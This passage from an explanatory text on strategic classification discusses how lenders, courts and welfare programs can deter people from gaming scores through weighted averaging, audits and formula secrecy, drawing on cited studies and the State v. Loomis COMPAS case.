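Averaging scores over a long period makes short-lived tricks less effective, but it also delays the reward for real change. Suppose a lender averages a borrower's last eight quarterly scores and the borrower is 10 points short of the minimum. A trick that lasts one quarter would have to raise that quarter's score by 80 points, which is out of reach for nearly everyone. But a borrower who has really improved by 10 points has to wait two years for the average to rise by the full 10. Giving older scores less weight is a compromise. If the latest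 score counts for a half, the one before for a quarter and so on, a real improvement of 10 points raises the result by 5 points in the first quarter, 7.5 by the second and 8.75 by the third. A 10-point trick that lasts one quarter never raises it by more than 5.

People new to credit have no past scores. Once borrowers know that lenders check past scores, those with foresight or helpful parents will start working to raise theirs earlier.

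### Audits

Lenders can call an employer, ask for bank statements or look up a diploma. An audit is a check like these with a consequence for a false report. It makes lying riskier without making real improvement harder, which neither lowering an input's weight nor smoothing the decision rule can do.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, work through an example with a loan applicant who falls short of the lender's bar. The applicant can earn a credential, which nobody can forge, or really raise their income, or fake the income, or overstate their assets. Acceptance is worth 1, rejection 0 and getting caught −1, so an applicant who is caught ends up 2 worse off than one who is accepted. The full price of a lie is what it takes to tell it plus 2 times the chance of detection:

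| Way to reach the bar | Cost without audits | At 5% detection | At 40% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn the credential | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Really raise income | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Fake the income | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Overstate assets | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The applicant overstates their assets when the detection rate is 5% but earns the credential when it is 40%, even though nothing about the applicant, the score or the honest options has changed. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti point out that the same kind of people could therefore game the score at one institution and improve at another, purely because of what happens to those who lie.

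The lender does not need to go as far as 40%. Overstating assets saves the applicant 0.4 compared with the credential, and each percentage point of detection adds 0.02 to the price, so 20% is enough. For income, 15% is enough. The general condition is

chance of detection × loss if caught ≥ saving from faking.

But the lender has to check both claims. If it checks assets 40% of the time and income 5% of the time, the applicant fakes the income for 0.4. When people have many possible lies and the lender can make only a fixed number of checks, choosing which combinations to cover is NP-hard. If the lender can buy as many checks as it likes at a fixed price each, there is an efficient method for deterring lies. The best policy may still leave some people lying, because deterring those with the least to lose can take more checks than it is worth.

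Audits push people toward improvement only if they have an honest option. An applicant who could neither earn the credential nor really raise their income would go on overstating their assets until the detection rate reached 40%, and would then give up. Close enough checks on courses would likewise lead a prisoner who cannot reach the low-risk class honestly to give up rather than improve.

### Why not check everything?

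Checks cost money, and some of them accuse honest people. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti add this second problem to a simpler version of their model, in which qualified applicants pass honestly and the others can only fake. Take 1,000 applicants, half of them qualified. Faking costs 0.2, the payoffs are the same as before, and an audit that catches fakers at a given rate wrongly flags honest people at a tenth of that rate:

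| Detection rate | Fakers accepted | Honest people wrongly flagged | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 0 | 50% |
| 20% | 400 | 10 | 59% |
| 40% | 0 | 20 | 98% |
| 80% | 0 | 40 | 96% |

At a checking rate of 40%, applicants gain nothing by faking. Checking more often deters nobody else and burdens only honest applicants. If the lender checked often enough and the penalty were harsh enough, honest people would stop applying too. The best rate is therefore the lowest one that makes faking unprofitable.

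The first row also shows why designers should choose audits and weights together. Without audits, everyone looks qualified on the item, so a designer who can only change the weights would have to drop it. With enough audits, the item can count in full again, and the honest applicants who depend on it still benefit.

A lender could get the same deterrence from fewer checks and a harsher penalty. A 40% detection rate with a loss of 2 deters as well as a 4% rate with a loss of 20, because the expected loss is 0.8 in both cases. With the harsher penalty, the lender wrongly flags 2 honest people instead of 20, but each of them loses ten times as much. If the harm grows with the square of the loss, the total harm to honest people is ten times as great. A lender that doesn't bear this harm will choose few checks and a severe penalty, even though more checks and a milder penalty would be better when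 everyone's welfare is counted. A pretrial office with few staff, working for a judge who can jail people, has the same incentive.

These theoretical results assume that people know the detection rate, that a small lie is as easy to catch as a big one, and that the audit compares the claim with a fact. COMPAS's checks mostly look for unusual or inconsistent answers instead, which makes false accusations more likely. Even a factual check can depend on interpretation. Virginia's pretrial officers disagreed about how many hours of work count as a job, so an audit by a stricter officer could mistake an honest answer for a lie.

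The same logic applies to officials. The officer who tried different answers for borderline defendants and the loan officers who re-entered applications had almost no chance of being caught. Software that saved every attempt would raise that chance without adding checks on defendants.

### The case for hiding the formula

Keeping the formula secret costs less than auditing. People who don't know which items matter will waste effort on the wrong ones or give up. In Kenya, 61% of the measured effects on the behavior of participants who saw only the prize went against what the formula rewarded. Among those who saw the formula, 75% of the effects went in the rewarded direction. Showing the ordinary formula raised its error by 23%, and the adjusted formula, when shown, was about 9% less accurate than the ordinary one kept hidden. Hiding the adjusted formula gave the most accurate results, but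 they were only 2% better than those from hiding the ordinary one.

There is similar evidence from outside the laboratory. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the Kenyan study, cites research from Colombia, where local officials learned the formula that decided who could join a welfare program. They then manipulated it by an amount equal to 7% of the national health and social security budget. Publishing the details of FICO's filter for authorized users would also mainly help the people it is meant to stop.

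Secrecy has limits even when the formula never leaks, because people can infer a good deal from the questions. Björkegren and colleagues also cite a study from Indonesia, in which a census that asked about flat-screen televisions led people to underreport owning one by 16% in a later survey, to look poorer. Nobody had told them how much a television counted. A defendant asked about drug use can likewise guess that the answer matters. The Kenyan participants had a week at a time to guess, whereas a professional with 30 SIM cards had months. Secrecy may therefore work better against people who would have done little harm than against people who sell their knowledge.

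### When can people game a published score?

The law professors Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg challenged the usual defense of secrecy in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019). They argue that harmful gaming is possible only under narrow conditions, even when an institution discloses a lot. An input must be loosely tied to what it stands for, people must be able to change it easily, and the changes must lead to wrong decisions. If any of these conditions is missing, there is no harmful gaming for secrecy to prevent.

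Their test separates the inputs in this field quite sharply:

| Input | How closely it follows real risk | Can people change it alone? | Harm from publishing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed court dates in the PSA | Closely | Only by going to court | None |
| Answers about drug use in COMPAS | The answer can be false | Yes, at once | Wrong decisions if nobody checks |
| Completed courses in PATTERN | Uncertain | Yes, over weeks or months | Some, if people choose courses for the points |
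| A stranger's card in a credit file | Hardly at all | Yes, for a fee | Wrong decisions |

The argument is convincing for most of the PSA. Its points are public, and a defendant can act on them only by going to court and avoiding new convictions. The argument is less convincing for questionnaires and credit scores, where people can easily change some inputs and have a reason to do so. The test also supports disclosing part of a formula. An agency that uses both records and questionnaire answers could publish the points for the records and withhold the rest.

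In *The Algorithm Game* (2018), law professors Jane Bambauer and Tal Zarsky describe gaming as a series of moves and countermoves. People change what an algorithm measures, and its designers respond by keeping the formula secret, making it more complicated, changing it often or switching to traits that people cannot alter. Each countermove also burdens people who never gamed the score. A complicated or changing formula is harder to satisfy honestly, and people cannot improve fixed traits through effort. Fair Isaac's first plan against rented cards, to ignore all authorized users, would have hurt honest spouses and children. Bambauer and Zarsky conclude that the law already favors some of these moves over others, often without anyone having decided that it should.

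### Can secrecy backfire?

If people cannot see the current rule, they may respond to old ones. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, model an institution that decides on one person after another and learns from its mistakes. Their example is college admissions, where applicants know past cut-offs but not this year's. In the model, each person guesses the current rule by averaging past ones, giving older rules less weight, and changes their features to suit the guess.

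Hiding the rule can then increase the number of mistakes, for two reasons:

- Beliefs lag behind. If each past rule counts for 90% as much as the one that followed it, a corrected rule takes about ten rounds to change most of what people believe, and the worst-case number of mistakes can be about ten times higher. In general the factor is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight that carries over, here 0.9.
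- The institution learns less from each case. When people can see a rule that they have no way to satisfy, they leave their features alone, so the institution sees the truth. When they have to guess, they may change their features anyway. If 20 different kinds of people can all make themselves look the same, the worst-case number of mistakes can be up to about 20 times higher.

Which factor applies depends on how long people's memories are. Both factors are worst cases, and they assume that people arrive in the worst possible order, that some rule would classify everyone correctly, and that the institution is not allowed to randomize its decisions. The result shows that secrecy can do serious damage, but not that it usually does.

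This is compatible with the Kenyan result. The Kenyan researchers fixed their formulas before people responded and did not update them, so participants' wrong guesses did little harm. Hiding the ordinary formula left its error only 3% higher than in weeks without any reward. An institution that keeps refitting its rule to people's responses is in the position that Shao and colleagues describe. A court that uses the same weights for a decade is not, whether the weights are published or secret, so the main dangers of secrecy for that court are different.

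### Loomis and the right to check a score

Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing him, the judge read a report that contained his COMPAS scores. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, treated the formula as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor the judge could see how it weighed his answers and his record.

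In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that the secrecy of the scoring method violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information. The Wisconsin Supreme Court replied that he could check the facts used in the score, since they came from his own answers and public records. It also barred judges from using the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and required written warnings in any report that contains a score. Judges must be warned that the company's claim of secrecy prevents disclosure of how the scores are calculated, and that some studies have raised questions about whether the scores classify too many minority offenders as higher risk.

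Checking the inputs can expose a wrong conviction date or an answer that the interviewer misheard. But a defendant who can confirm that he has six arrests and no steady job still cannot find out how much each fact added to his score, or whether the software added them up correctly. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's poor understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem in the case.

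Preventing gaming would have been a weak reason to keep the formula from Loomis. By sentencing, his record was fixed and he had given his answers, so he could not have used the weights to change the score the judge saw. The risk was that later defendants might learn from his lawyer what to say. A court could address that by ordering disclosure to the defense and barring further disclosure, as courts do with other trade secrets.

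Publishing a risk score's formula lets outsiders find mistakes. New Jersey lawyers, for example, recalculate their clients' PSA scores. The COMPAS formula is not published, so defendants have to trust the company to catch its own mistakes.
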